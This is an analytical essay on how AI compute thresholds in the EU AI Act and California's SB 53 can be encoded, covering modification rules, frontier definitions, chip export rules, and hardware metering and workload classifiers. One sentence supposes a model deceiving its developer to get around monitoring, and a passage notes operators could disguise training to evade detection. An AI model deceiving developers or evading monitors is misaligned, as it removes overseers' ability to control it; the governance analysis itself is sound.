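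The threshold is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. With the 6PD formula, the original run takes 6 · P · D₁ and an ordinary fine-tuning run takes 6 · P · D₂, where D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens. The number of parameters, P, cancels out, so the fine-tuning run exceeds the threshold when D₂ is more than a third of D₁. A company fine-tuning a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to use more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed it.

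A modifier that meets the test must document its own changes and the data it used, but need not document the original model. If the original carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took, because many developers don't publish it. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. For a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and carries no systemic risk, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 if the modifier knows the total and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't, ninety times lower. Customers who modify a model can therefore become providers because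 its developer didn't publish the total.

An encoder would also have trouble with incorrect cross-references. The test cites paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", but that paragraph is about enforcement in the first year, and the definition is in paragraph 118. The section on notification cites paragraph 60 for the one-third threshold, which is in paragraph 63. A lawyer would notice these errors, but software that followed the references automatically would load the wrong text.

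### Two modifications in a row

Suppose a developer releases a model that took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it carries systemic risk. A search company trains it further with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the result. A carmaker then trains the search company's version with another 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 8 × 10^24, and the search company is below it at 29 per cent. The carmaker's share is also 29 per cent if "the original model" means the developer's, or 23 per cent if it means the version the carmaker started from, whose total training compute is 3.1 × 10^25. Neither company becomes a provider, although together they have added 1.4 × 10^25, or 58 per cent of the original. The European Commission's guidelines have no rule for adding up successive modifications by unconnected companies.

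The verdict depends on who did the work and what they knew:

| Who made the two modifications | Comparison | Does a modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer, or contractors working for it | None: both belong to the original model, now at 3.8 × 10^25 | No, and the developer's duties continue |
| One other company | 58% if it adds them together, 29% each if not | Yes if it adds them, which the guidelines don't address |
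| Two unconnected companies that know the original total | 29%, then 29% or 23% | No |
| Two unconnected companies that can neither learn nor estimate it | 7 × 10^24 against about 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes, both |

For one company making two modifications, adding them is the better reading, since otherwise any company could avoid the test by splitting its modification in two. For two companies, the Commission's reasoning suggests the gap is a mistake. It set the line at a third because it thought the original provider could not foresee how a larger modification would change the risk. A provider that cannot foresee the effect of a 58 per cent modification made in one step is unlikely to foresee it when two companies each make part of the modification.

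A cumulative rule would close the gap by adding up the compute used for all modifications since the last provider's version. The carmaker would become a provider because of work the search company did, and would need the search company's compute figure as well as the developer's. The Commission could also treat the carmaker as a provider without a new rule, because its one-third test is only indicative and it promises to assess each case, but a program that applies only that test couldn't do so.

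A modification of 7 × 10^24 FLOP is still unusual. It takes nearly five million H100 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present, and adopted it mainly for the future, as companies use more compute for modification.

If the 30 per cent margin of error applies to both figures, the search company's true share could be anywhere from 16 to 54 per cent. A program that accounts for this error would return "undetermined" for the company.

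The one-third test also works badly with the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more. The Commission's rule counts the compute behind the existing weights, so the modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the modification used only 31 per cent as much compute as the original training, so the second company is not the modified model's provider, and the developer never trained a model above the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose notifying the regulator once the combined total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold, but they don't specify which company should do it.

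### Verdicts on planned runs

The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start before a model passes the threshold, so a program may have to evaluate the predicate on a planned run. If the provider's estimate before pre-training is below 10^25, it must still monitor, throughout the model's lifecycle, both the compute it has used and the compute it expects to use.

Suppose a cluster will perform 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day and the developer plans to train for 60 to 90 days, for a total of between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. A program can return false if the longest run would stay below the threshold and true if the shortest would exceed it, but here the threshold lies between the two totals, so neither condition is met. The Commission expects a notification if the provider can foresee that passing the threshold is "reasonably likely", whereas Erben and colleagues use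 the phrase "reasonable certainty". A developer that thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of training for the full 90 days might have to notify under the Commission's wording but not theirs.

A training run can also end up smaller than planned. If a company plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, notifies the Commission, and then stops at 6 × 10^24 because the model is disappointing, its notification was correct when sent. But the model never meets the condition, so the duties that come with systemic risk never begin. An encoding therefore needs separate predicates for "will exceed" and "has exceeded". A program that used the planned figure for both would impose those duties on a model that never qualified. The Commission's rules on notification don't cover withdrawing one, much as the British Nationality Act had no provision for withdrawing an abandoned baby's citizenship.

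SB 53's definitions mix tenses. A frontier developer can be someone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If an encoder reads "was trained" literally, nobody becomes a frontier developer until the run has passed the threshold, and the words about starting and intending have no effect. The literal reading could matter if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring when the run has reached 7 × 10^25 operations. Under the Act, as AGORA reproduces it, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days if it involves a frontier model, but reporting is voluntary for other models.

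### When a developer knows

Erben and colleagues divide the run-up to training into stages. Developers plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead, when their compute estimates are still very uncertain. They design the model's architecture 1 to 3 months ahead and run small-scale experiments 2 to 6 weeks ahead. Between two weeks and a few days before training, they commit the chips and fix the configuration. Erben and colleagues would treat this commitment as the point at which the developer knows, because the compute estimate is then reliable and the developer has not yet used most of the compute. They based the timings on limited public information and inferences from how companies plan large investments.

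The study's summary gives different timings, placing the developer's knowledge one to three weeks before training and the final decision on compute three to four weeks before. The timing determines whether the two-week limit requires notice before training starts. A developer that knows three weeks ahead must notify the Commission at least a week before the start. One that knows only five days ahead can lawfully wait until nine days after the start, when a 90-day run is a tenth complete.

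SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These aims conflict to some extent, because a definition based on planned compute gives developers an early answer, but outsiders can more easily check compute that has already been used.

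### Continuous training

Some developers may stop training models in separate runs and instead update one model indefinitely, so there would be no moment at which they commit to a run. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notification when a provider commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold "within a defined time-frame", but they don't propose a length. Suppose a model has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer adds 1.5 × 10^23 a week. It will cross the 10^25 threshold in the fourteenth week. The same plan would require notification now under a 26-week window but not under a 12-week one.

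Recital 111 of the Act refers to activities "prior to deployment", but the European Commission expects providers to monitor compute after release too. An encoder can reconcile the two by treating each update as a new deployment, so that the training for an update comes before its deployment. The total then keeps growing without ever resetting. If a company always starts its next model from the weights of the last one, all its releases could count as one model under the Commission's lifecycle rule, while a competitor that trains each generation from scratch would start each count at zero.

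## Deciding which models are "frontier models"

Once a developer has decided which runs belong to a model and added up their compute, a program only has to compare the total with a threshold, such as 10^26 operations. The threshold stands in for a phrase such as "frontier model", which refers to the most capable models of the day. That group changes every few months while the legislature's threshold stays fixed, so a program can make the comparison correctly and still misclassify models.

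### Two meanings of "frontier"

The word "frontier" entered policy debates in 2023 with a paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, they defined frontier models as highly capable models that may have dangerous capabilities that could pose severe risks to public safety. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon meets that standard no matter how many better models exist. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published in May 2024, instead refer to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. By that standard, an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model because its competitors have improved.

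The choice between these meanings determines which way a compute threshold should move. Developers keep reaching the same capability with less compute, so a regulator worried about a particular dangerous capability should lower the threshold over time. A regulator who wants to watch the leading models should raise it, because the leaders keep using more compute. Erben and colleagues list this choice among the questions the EU has to answer before anyone can say where its threshold should be.

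The EU's AI Act doesn't use the word "frontier", but its definition follows the relative meaning. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if they equal or surpass those "recorded" in the leading general-purpose models. This is hard to encode directly because it doesn't settle how many models belong in the comparison group, how many of them a new model must match, or which tests to use. If the three most advanced models score 90, 85 and 80 on an agreed test, for example, it is unclear whether a new model that scores 82 qualifies. "Recorded" also suggests that someone has tested the leading models and kept the results, which may not be true of a model that its developer uses only internally. A program can avoid all of these questions by using the presumption at 10^25 FLOP.

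California's SB 53 makes no such comparison. Under the statute, a foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and operations on whole numbers (integers) count as well as floating-point ones. Including integer operations closes a gap in the EU's definition, which counts only floating-point operations. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* gives the three conditions for a foundation model: broad training data, a design for general output, and adaptability to many different tasks. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins would presumably not qualify, however much compute its training used. The law aims to prevent catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But a fixed compute threshold tracks neither how advanced a model is relative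 to others, as the word "frontier" implies, nor how much harm it could cause.

Other American lawmakers have copied the number. The original version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from larger ones and set a minimum compute cost of $100 million, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois enacted a matching definition in SB 315, and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, uses it too. Michelle Lopes Maldonado compares these texts in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

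Congress had passed no frontier AI law by December 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes two further proposals: the House FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and a bipartisan Senate draft. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) find it unclear what an AI law would look like in the new Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

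California may widen its rules first. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory safety standards, independent oversight and emergency shutdown orders. Accounts of the plan differ on who would have to comply. The standards would apply to "all AI companies" according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), to major developers of advanced models according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and to every large frontier company according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Any resulting bill will have to pick one of these groups and define it.

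### The threshold as a classifier

A threshold can err by including models that are not frontier models or by excluding models that are. The table applies the EU and Californian thresholds to five invented models, taking the relative meaning of "frontier" as correct.

| Model | Training compute | Among the most advanced? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest model so far | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, correctly | Yes, correctly |
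| An expensive disappointment, no better than last year's models | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes: over-inclusion | Yes: over-inclusion |
| An efficient model that matches the largest | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes, correctly | No: under-inclusion |
| A two-year-old former leader | 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes: over-inclusion | No, correctly |
| A small model distilled from the largest, and nearly as good | 5 × 10^24 | Arguably | No: under-inclusion | No: under-inclusion |

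Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 corrects the classification of the former leader but misclassifies the efficient model. No single threshold classifies all five models correctly, because the disappointing model used far more compute than two better ones. These are deliberately difficult cases, and the table omits the many small models that both thresholds correctly exclude.

Under the EU Act, a rebuttal can exclude a model that was wrongly included, and a designation can include one that was wrongly left out. SB 53 has neither procedure, so a model misclassified by the 10^26 test stays misclassified until the legislature changes the definition.

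### Over-inclusion

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP, according to Rijo. The earliest was GPT-4, released in March 2023. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch's 33 include all of those, 13 to 23 of the 33, or roughly 40 to 70 per cent, fell outside the group they think regulators should examine. The count is cumulative, so it includes models that newer ones have overtaken, but their compute totals never fall and the presumption still applies to them.

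This is why the study recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26. It argues that regulators have the staff to evaluate only a limited number of models thoroughly, and that the current threshold covers previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk.

A tenfold increase in the threshold would not last long. The study estimates that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate developers cover a factor of ten in 17 to 20 months. It took a similar 23 months to get from GPT-4, which reached 10^25 in March 2023, to xAI's Grok 3, which became the first model to pass 10^26 in February 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. On those figures, the American threshold will cover about as many models by 2027 as the European one did in June 2025. No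 model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration first used that threshold in its 2023 executive order.

Over-inclusion matters more when the resulting duties are heavier. An unnecessary letter to a regulator takes little effort, but developers in the European group must also evaluate their models, reduce risks and protect the weights from theft. Maldonado calls this burden a compliance tax on developers whose models pose nothing like catastrophic risk.

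The European Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and the AI Act requires it to do so as technology changes. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August, and in October Rijo still gave the threshold as 10^25.

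### Under-inclusion

Evidence of the opposite error is harder to collect, because nobody has to notify a regulator about a model that falls below the threshold, but the mechanisms are well known. Besides distillation, Maldonado lists quantisation (storing a model's weights with fewer bits) and pruning (removing parameters that contribute little), each of which yields a cheaper model that keeps much of the original's ability. New York's legislature wrote a provision to address distillation, but the March 2026 amendments removed it.

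According to Erben and colleagues, compute is a fair guide to a model's average performance over many tasks but an unreliable guide to its performance on any single task. After pre-training, the choice of technique may matter more than the amount of compute. This is a problem for laws aimed at specific abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because a developer could improve one ability sharply with a little extra training.

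Two statements about Anthropic suggest that leading models have stayed below 10^26 operations. Willison (2025), a software developer, posted a note in March 2025 in which the writer of an article reported that Anthropic had contacted him after publication about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its most capable model. The company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not be considered a 10^26 model, though future models would be much bigger. According to a statement reported on 4 December 2026, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, and some of those models advanced the frontier.

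If the December statement is right, some models that almost anyone would call frontier models fall below the threshold. But the statement included no counting method. If it covers only pre-training, some of these models may be above the threshold under SB 53, which also counts reinforcement learning. Settling this would require the compute figures for each stage of training.

A company that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer even when its other models fall below that threshold. If it is also a large frontier developer, its published safety framework applies to the whole organisation, but it owes a transparency report only for its frontier models. According to the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a "catastrophic risk" must arise from a frontier model. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore cannot pose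 a catastrophic risk in the Act's sense, whatever its capabilities. An encoder who follows the definitions will write the compute test into every rule that depends on that term, so a mistake about whether a model passes the test will affect all of those rules.

### A number few people can check

People outside the companies often can't tell whether a model is above the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, no current foundation model meets the threshold, which is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 passed it in February 2025, before California enacted the law, and that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

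The Brookings claim is the weaker one. Models several orders of magnitude below 10^26 would be at 10^23 or 10^24, but Epoch had already counted 33 models at or above 10^25. The Brookings article also puts five to eight companies under the law's jurisdiction, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that no model qualifies, since a company becomes a frontier developer only by training a frontier model or starting to. Still, Epoch's figures are estimates by outsiders. The 30 per cent error that the EU allows wouldn't bring Grok 4 near the threshold, but it could easily misclassify a model estimated at 1.2 × 10^26.

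SB 53 doesn't do much to help, because the transparency report contents listed by Mondaq include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. If a company publishes no such report for a model, a reader can't tell whether the company counted the compute and got a total below 10^26, counted it by the wrong rule, or broke the law. An outsider running the predicate would have to enter an estimate or accept "undetermined" as the answer.

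### Chips designed to fit the rule

American export controls are an earlier case of a numerical threshold in a technical field, and the affected companies responded by redesigning their products. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.

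Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second and a score of 4,992. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed and score but a transfer rate of 400. The rule joined its conditions with "and", so it did not cover a chip that met only one.

A year later the department dropped the transfer rate and added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Exporters had to notify the government about chips in a lower tier, which began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, which put it 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 score limit and about 9 per cent below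 the 3.2 density limit. The rule did not limit how fast a chip could read its own memory, which strongly affects how well it runs trained models. The H20 read its memory faster than the H100, which the rule restricted. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well.

A developer of AI models has less control than a chip designer, who can fix a product's ratings before making it. Heim and Koessler argue that evasion hurts the developer, because less compute means a weaker model. That deterrent has no parallel in the A800's case, but their argument is about large reductions. A developer that stops at 9.8 × 10^25 instead of 1.05 × 10^26 gives up less than 7 per cent of its compute, and probably very little capability. According to Brookings, some observers worry about this kind of cliff in SB 53, and about companies arranging their business to stay under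 its revenue test. A developer near the line can also use gaps in the counting rules, for example by leaving the last stage of training to another company.

### Tests on the company

The alternatives to a fixed compute threshold mostly shift the difficulty to another input. Of these, lawmakers have adopted revenue tests most readily. A California State Assembly committee added a $100 million annual revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small startups, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million. The final version counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Only developers above the threshold have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework.

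Revenue is easy to encode because accountants already calculate it under settled rules. But it measures the company's sales, not any property of the model. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold almost nothing could train the most capable model in the world without being a "large" developer. The classification also lags behind growth, so a company whose revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become "large" until January 2028.

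A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses several measures of size to get around this. They include a market valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, $500 million in annual research spending and more than 500 AI employees, alongside revenue and the 10^26 test. The company must also control systems with frontier capabilities. A laboratory with investors but no customers would count as large on several of these measures. The drawback is that the test needs more inputs, some of them no firmer than a compute estimate. A private company's valuation, for example, is based on what its latest investors agreed to pay.

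### Tests on capability

Testing what a model can do would replace the proxy with a measure closer to the property the laws are meant to regulate. Rijo quotes a definition of this kind from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under this definition, a general-purpose model is a frontier model if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on a range of ordinary benchmarks or tests for high-risk capabilities.

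Because the comparison is with year-old models, several developers can be at the frontier at once. If the best model from a year ago scores 60, new models scoring 65, 72 and 80 all qualify. The class also updates without legislative action. Of the five models in the table, this definition would include the largest, the efficient one and the distilled one, and exclude the disappointing one and the former leader, which matches the column of correct answers.

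A capability test needs inputs that nobody can compute from a log. Someone has to choose the tests and decide how to classify a model that scores higher than existing models on some and lower on others. Someone also has to keep a dated list of widely deployed models and decide whether it includes models available only to selected customers. The model can't be tested until training is well advanced, so a capability test can't trigger duties that are supposed to apply before or during training, such as protecting the weights. The developer usually runs the tests itself and has a reason to prefer a lower score if a higher one brings regulation.

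Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Having one public body choose the tests would remove some of the disagreement, but every developer's status would depend on how quickly that body worked. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, a news article on their report, the experts who advised California in 2025 accepted compute as an "initial filter" but wanted the decision to be based mainly on evaluations of risk and of a model's effects in use.

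### Thresholds that move

An easier fix is to keep the compute test and change the number. Erben and colleagues suggest either reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest models, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. The largest run in the table is 5 × 10^26, so that rule gives a threshold of 5 × 10^25, which includes the efficient model and excludes the former leader. It misclassifies two of the five models, while each fixed threshold misclassified three.

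However, the formula needs a figure that few companies publish, and it makes one company's legal status depend on another's plans. If a competitor trains a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold doubles to 10^26 and the rule no longer covers the efficient model, even if it still matches the best. A developer planning a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations couldn't know in advance whether the rule would cover it.

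Reviews by officials avoid this, since a developer can rely on the number until someone announces a new one, but they raise the question of who can announce it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have had a state agency update its definition every year by regulation, according to LegiPlex. Drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but under the final version the Department of Technology only recommends changes, which the legislature must pass as law. This protects developers from sudden changes by officials and makes the Californian number harder to change than the European one. The Commission had not managed to change the European number either.

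Anyone reviewing the threshold also faces the conflict between the two meanings of "frontier". Erben and colleagues list better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, and regulators' limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given capability as reasons to raise it. They add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models appeared, which is a reason to review the threshold often and not to expect any one review to settle the matter.

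### Designation by an authority

The last alternative is to let an official decide, as the EU Act does through designation. The Act can therefore still cover the efficient and distilled models in the table. The US government's notice to Nvidia about the H20 worked similarly. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay just within the export limits, so the government restricted it by name.

An official who decides case by case can weigh evidence that no formula lists, but needs staff, time and criteria that will survive a challenge in court. According to LexisNexis, the Commission's internal note of February 2026 listed the criteria for systemic risk among its lower priorities, though it was uncertain whether that meant no action during the year. Designation is the easiest input for a program, which only has to read a yes or no from a published list. But the model's developer can't calculate beforehand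 what the official will decide.

Anthropic's draft federal bill relies even less on a formula. According to The News International, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and only a federal judge in Washington could order the block. This test suits a power to stop a model, which officials would use rarely and on specific evidence. It would be a poor way to choose which models to examine, because someone must already have found the threat.

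Designation has a milder form of the same weakness. The Commission can designate only models it knows about. The developer of a model below the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission only if the model has high-impact capabilities anyway, and the developer may be the only one able to test for them.

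## What chips and software can check

Regulators depend on developers for most of the facts in these rules, but hardware could measure the amount of computation directly. To evaluate "this run exceeds 10^26 FLOP", a machine would have to count the operations on each chip, identify which chips are training the same model, separate training from other work, add up the counts, compare the total with the threshold, and report the result or stop the run. The comparison is trivial, but most of the other steps depend at some point on a declaration by the operator, the company that runs the chips.

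### 25,000 chips for 93 days

Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and achieves 50 per cent of that on average. By the Commission's hardware formula, a cluster of 25,000 such chips reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 93 days:

10^26 ÷ (25,000 · 10^15 · 0.5) = 8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 93 days

Each chip performs 4 × 10^21 operations in that time, or 1/25,000 of the threshold. A chip that answered customers' questions for the same 93 days at the same utilisation would have the same count. Nobody can detect the violation from one chip's count, so the chips have to share their counts or send them to a computer that combines them.

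| Step | What instruments could observe | What someone has to declare | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter each chip | Operations, data traffic, power | That the readings are genuine, if the operator's software collects them | Counters on the chips, without an independent meter |
| Find the chips that work together | Connections between chips | Which model the connected chips are training | Cloud providers' records; encrypted links on a small scale |
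| Classify the workload | Patterns in power use and chip activity | Whether the results will train a model | Experimental classifiers |
| Add up | Counts that chips attach to their data | The history of weights and data from outside | Developers' own estimates; a published design for an automatic tally |
| Compare | The total so far | The planned total | Ordinary software |
| Report or refuse | A signed statement or a blocked operation | Any explanation the regulator needs | Notifications that developers write |

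### Metering each chip

Nvidia's chips already record their power use, temperature, clock speed and data traffic. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), such readings, taken once a second, reliably reveal language model training when the operator cooperates. But the operator's own software reads the counters and passes on the values, so for a regulator they are closer to a declaration by the operator than to an observation, even though the chip measured them.

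*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an independent meter called a flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, monitor the data and instructions going into and out of the chip, and sign statements about them with a secret key. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase the key, so it could no longer sign valid statements.

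*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several kinds of data that could feed the meter. The instructions sent to a chip show which calculations it should perform, but they are good evidence only if the chip follows them. Power readings are hard to falsify but give only an approximate count of the calculations. The paper's most robust design puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data can enter or leave the chip, so the regulator has to trust less of the chip's internal machinery.

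An early prototype uses power measurements. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the full system into their designs, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier training for 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers had started when the report came out in April 2025, the changeover would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Retrofitting, for example by replacing a server's network card, would be quicker.

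The meter also needs a legal setting, because California's threshold includes integer operations and the EU's does not.

### Finding the chips that work together

Chips that train one model exchange results constantly, so the connections between them are good evidence of a shared job. Petrie and Aarne describe how to get a reliable list of these connections. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor either asks an outside authority to approve its connections or looks up the other chips' public keys in a local table. It then encrypts its output and gives the decryption key only to the chips on the list. A chip left off the list can't read the data, so the job fails unless the list is complete.

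By one rough estimate, encrypting the fast links between H100s would take about 3 per cent of each chip's computing power. Nvidia already offered a form of encrypted computing in April 2025, but it covered only a single server, and 25,000 chips would fill about 3,000 eight-chip servers.

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider already has some evidence of how much compute the developer used. Erben and colleagues suggest that a customer with tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough has probably done a large training run. Billing records give an upper bound on the compute, since they show how many chip-hours the customer paid for. This evidence is weaker when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. An EU regulator would also need help from other governments, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

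A perfect map of the connections does not show which model the chips are training. The 25,000 chips could train one model for 93 days or three unrelated models for 31 days each, and the network would look the same. To tell these cases apart, a program has to follow the weights from job to job, as in the graph of runs.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means deciding from observed or declared data whether a computation is training, inference or something else. It is possible because chips used for training repeatedly calculate, exchange results and update the weights, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle.

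*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites two earlier classifiers that learned from labelled examples and reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. Kimpson's method needs no examples of training workloads. The operator declares what a chip will do, and the inspector records the electric current the chip draws while doing that work. In the experiment, the declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. A statistical model learned the pattern of these recordings and then flagged anything that didn't resemble them.

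The experiment used one Nvidia H200 chip and a small language model of 168 million parameters. Over a day of testing, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had mixed into the declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 25,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 2,800 an hour. They would also need a rule for combining the alarms before they could act on them.

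Setting up the monitor is a kind of encoding, and it can go wrong even if nobody cheats. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip idled, which any inspector would notice. When Kimpson instead used the idle recordings to set the alarm level, but not to teach the model what permitted work looked like, the level was so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. To expose this error, the inspector has to give the monitor some known training and check that it responds, much as a test case with a known answer exposes a reversed inequality.

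Classifiers also mistake other workloads for training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) lists five non-training workloads with similar power patterns, including a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI and a stream of inference requests at regular intervals. Three classification methods labelled all five as training in at least 97 per cent of cases. Operators can also lower detection rates by disguising training, so results from cooperative tests are a best case.

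A classifier can identify the physical activity correctly and still give the wrong legal answer. Suppose 26,000 chips work for 93 days on one model, with 21,000 updating its weights and 5,000 generating the answers it learns from in reinforcement learning. Generating an answer is physically the same whether the answer goes to a customer or into training, so the classifier labels those 5,000 chips as inference and counts 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP. California's total includes reinforcement learning, which brings it to 1.04 × 10^26.

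### Adding up the counts

Petrie and Aarne's tally avoids counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. In the proposed design, each guarantee processor keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work has reached it, and attaches the whole list to the data it sends. When two lists contain the same chip, the processor keeps the higher count. Chip A's list then has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which adds up to 3,000.

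Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so the list for 25,000 chips would take less than a megabyte. A full record of the calculations would be far larger, at roughly 10 kilobytes per second for each chip by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. For the example cluster, that is 250 megabytes per second, or about two million gigabytes over the run.

The tally would record all the work that could have influenced a result, which differs from what the law counts. Like the hardware formula, it would include evaluations run on the training chips. It might omit work whose results never leave a chip, even when the Commission counts that work, as it does rejected practice problems.

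When engineers abandon part of a training run, the measured total can depend on whether they restart the chips. In the proposed design, a chip's count starts at zero when the chip restarts, and a saved copy of the model carries the counts from when it was saved. Suppose engineers abandon ten days of training and return to an earlier copy. If they also restart the chips, the total leaves out those ten days. If they don't, the total includes them, which adds about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A run that put 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP into the final model would then be recorded as 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, above a threshold of 10^26.

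Anything brought in from outside the system needs its origin explained. Weights and synthetic data made on ordinary chips arrive without a count of the computation used to produce them, which may be large. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor log a hash of each incoming dataset, a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor could inspect the data and confirm, for example, that people wrote it, so the automatic total of computation depends on a human judgement.

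### Comparing, reporting and refusing

The example run adds about 1 per cent of the threshold each day. If the meter has an error of 10 per cent, the program can't determine whether the run has crossed the threshold for about nine days on either side of the crossing, and should return "undetermined". A more precise meter shortens that period, but the program still can't apply a duty to notify in advance without the developer's plan.

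The chips could use a verdict in several ways. Petrie and colleagues describe four broad categories of guarantee, along with binding commitments, a voluntary form of rule.

| Guarantee | Effect in the 10^26 example |
|---|---|
| Verification | The chips sign a statement that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP, and the operator shows it to a regulator |
| Rules | The chips block any operation that would take a run above 10^26 |
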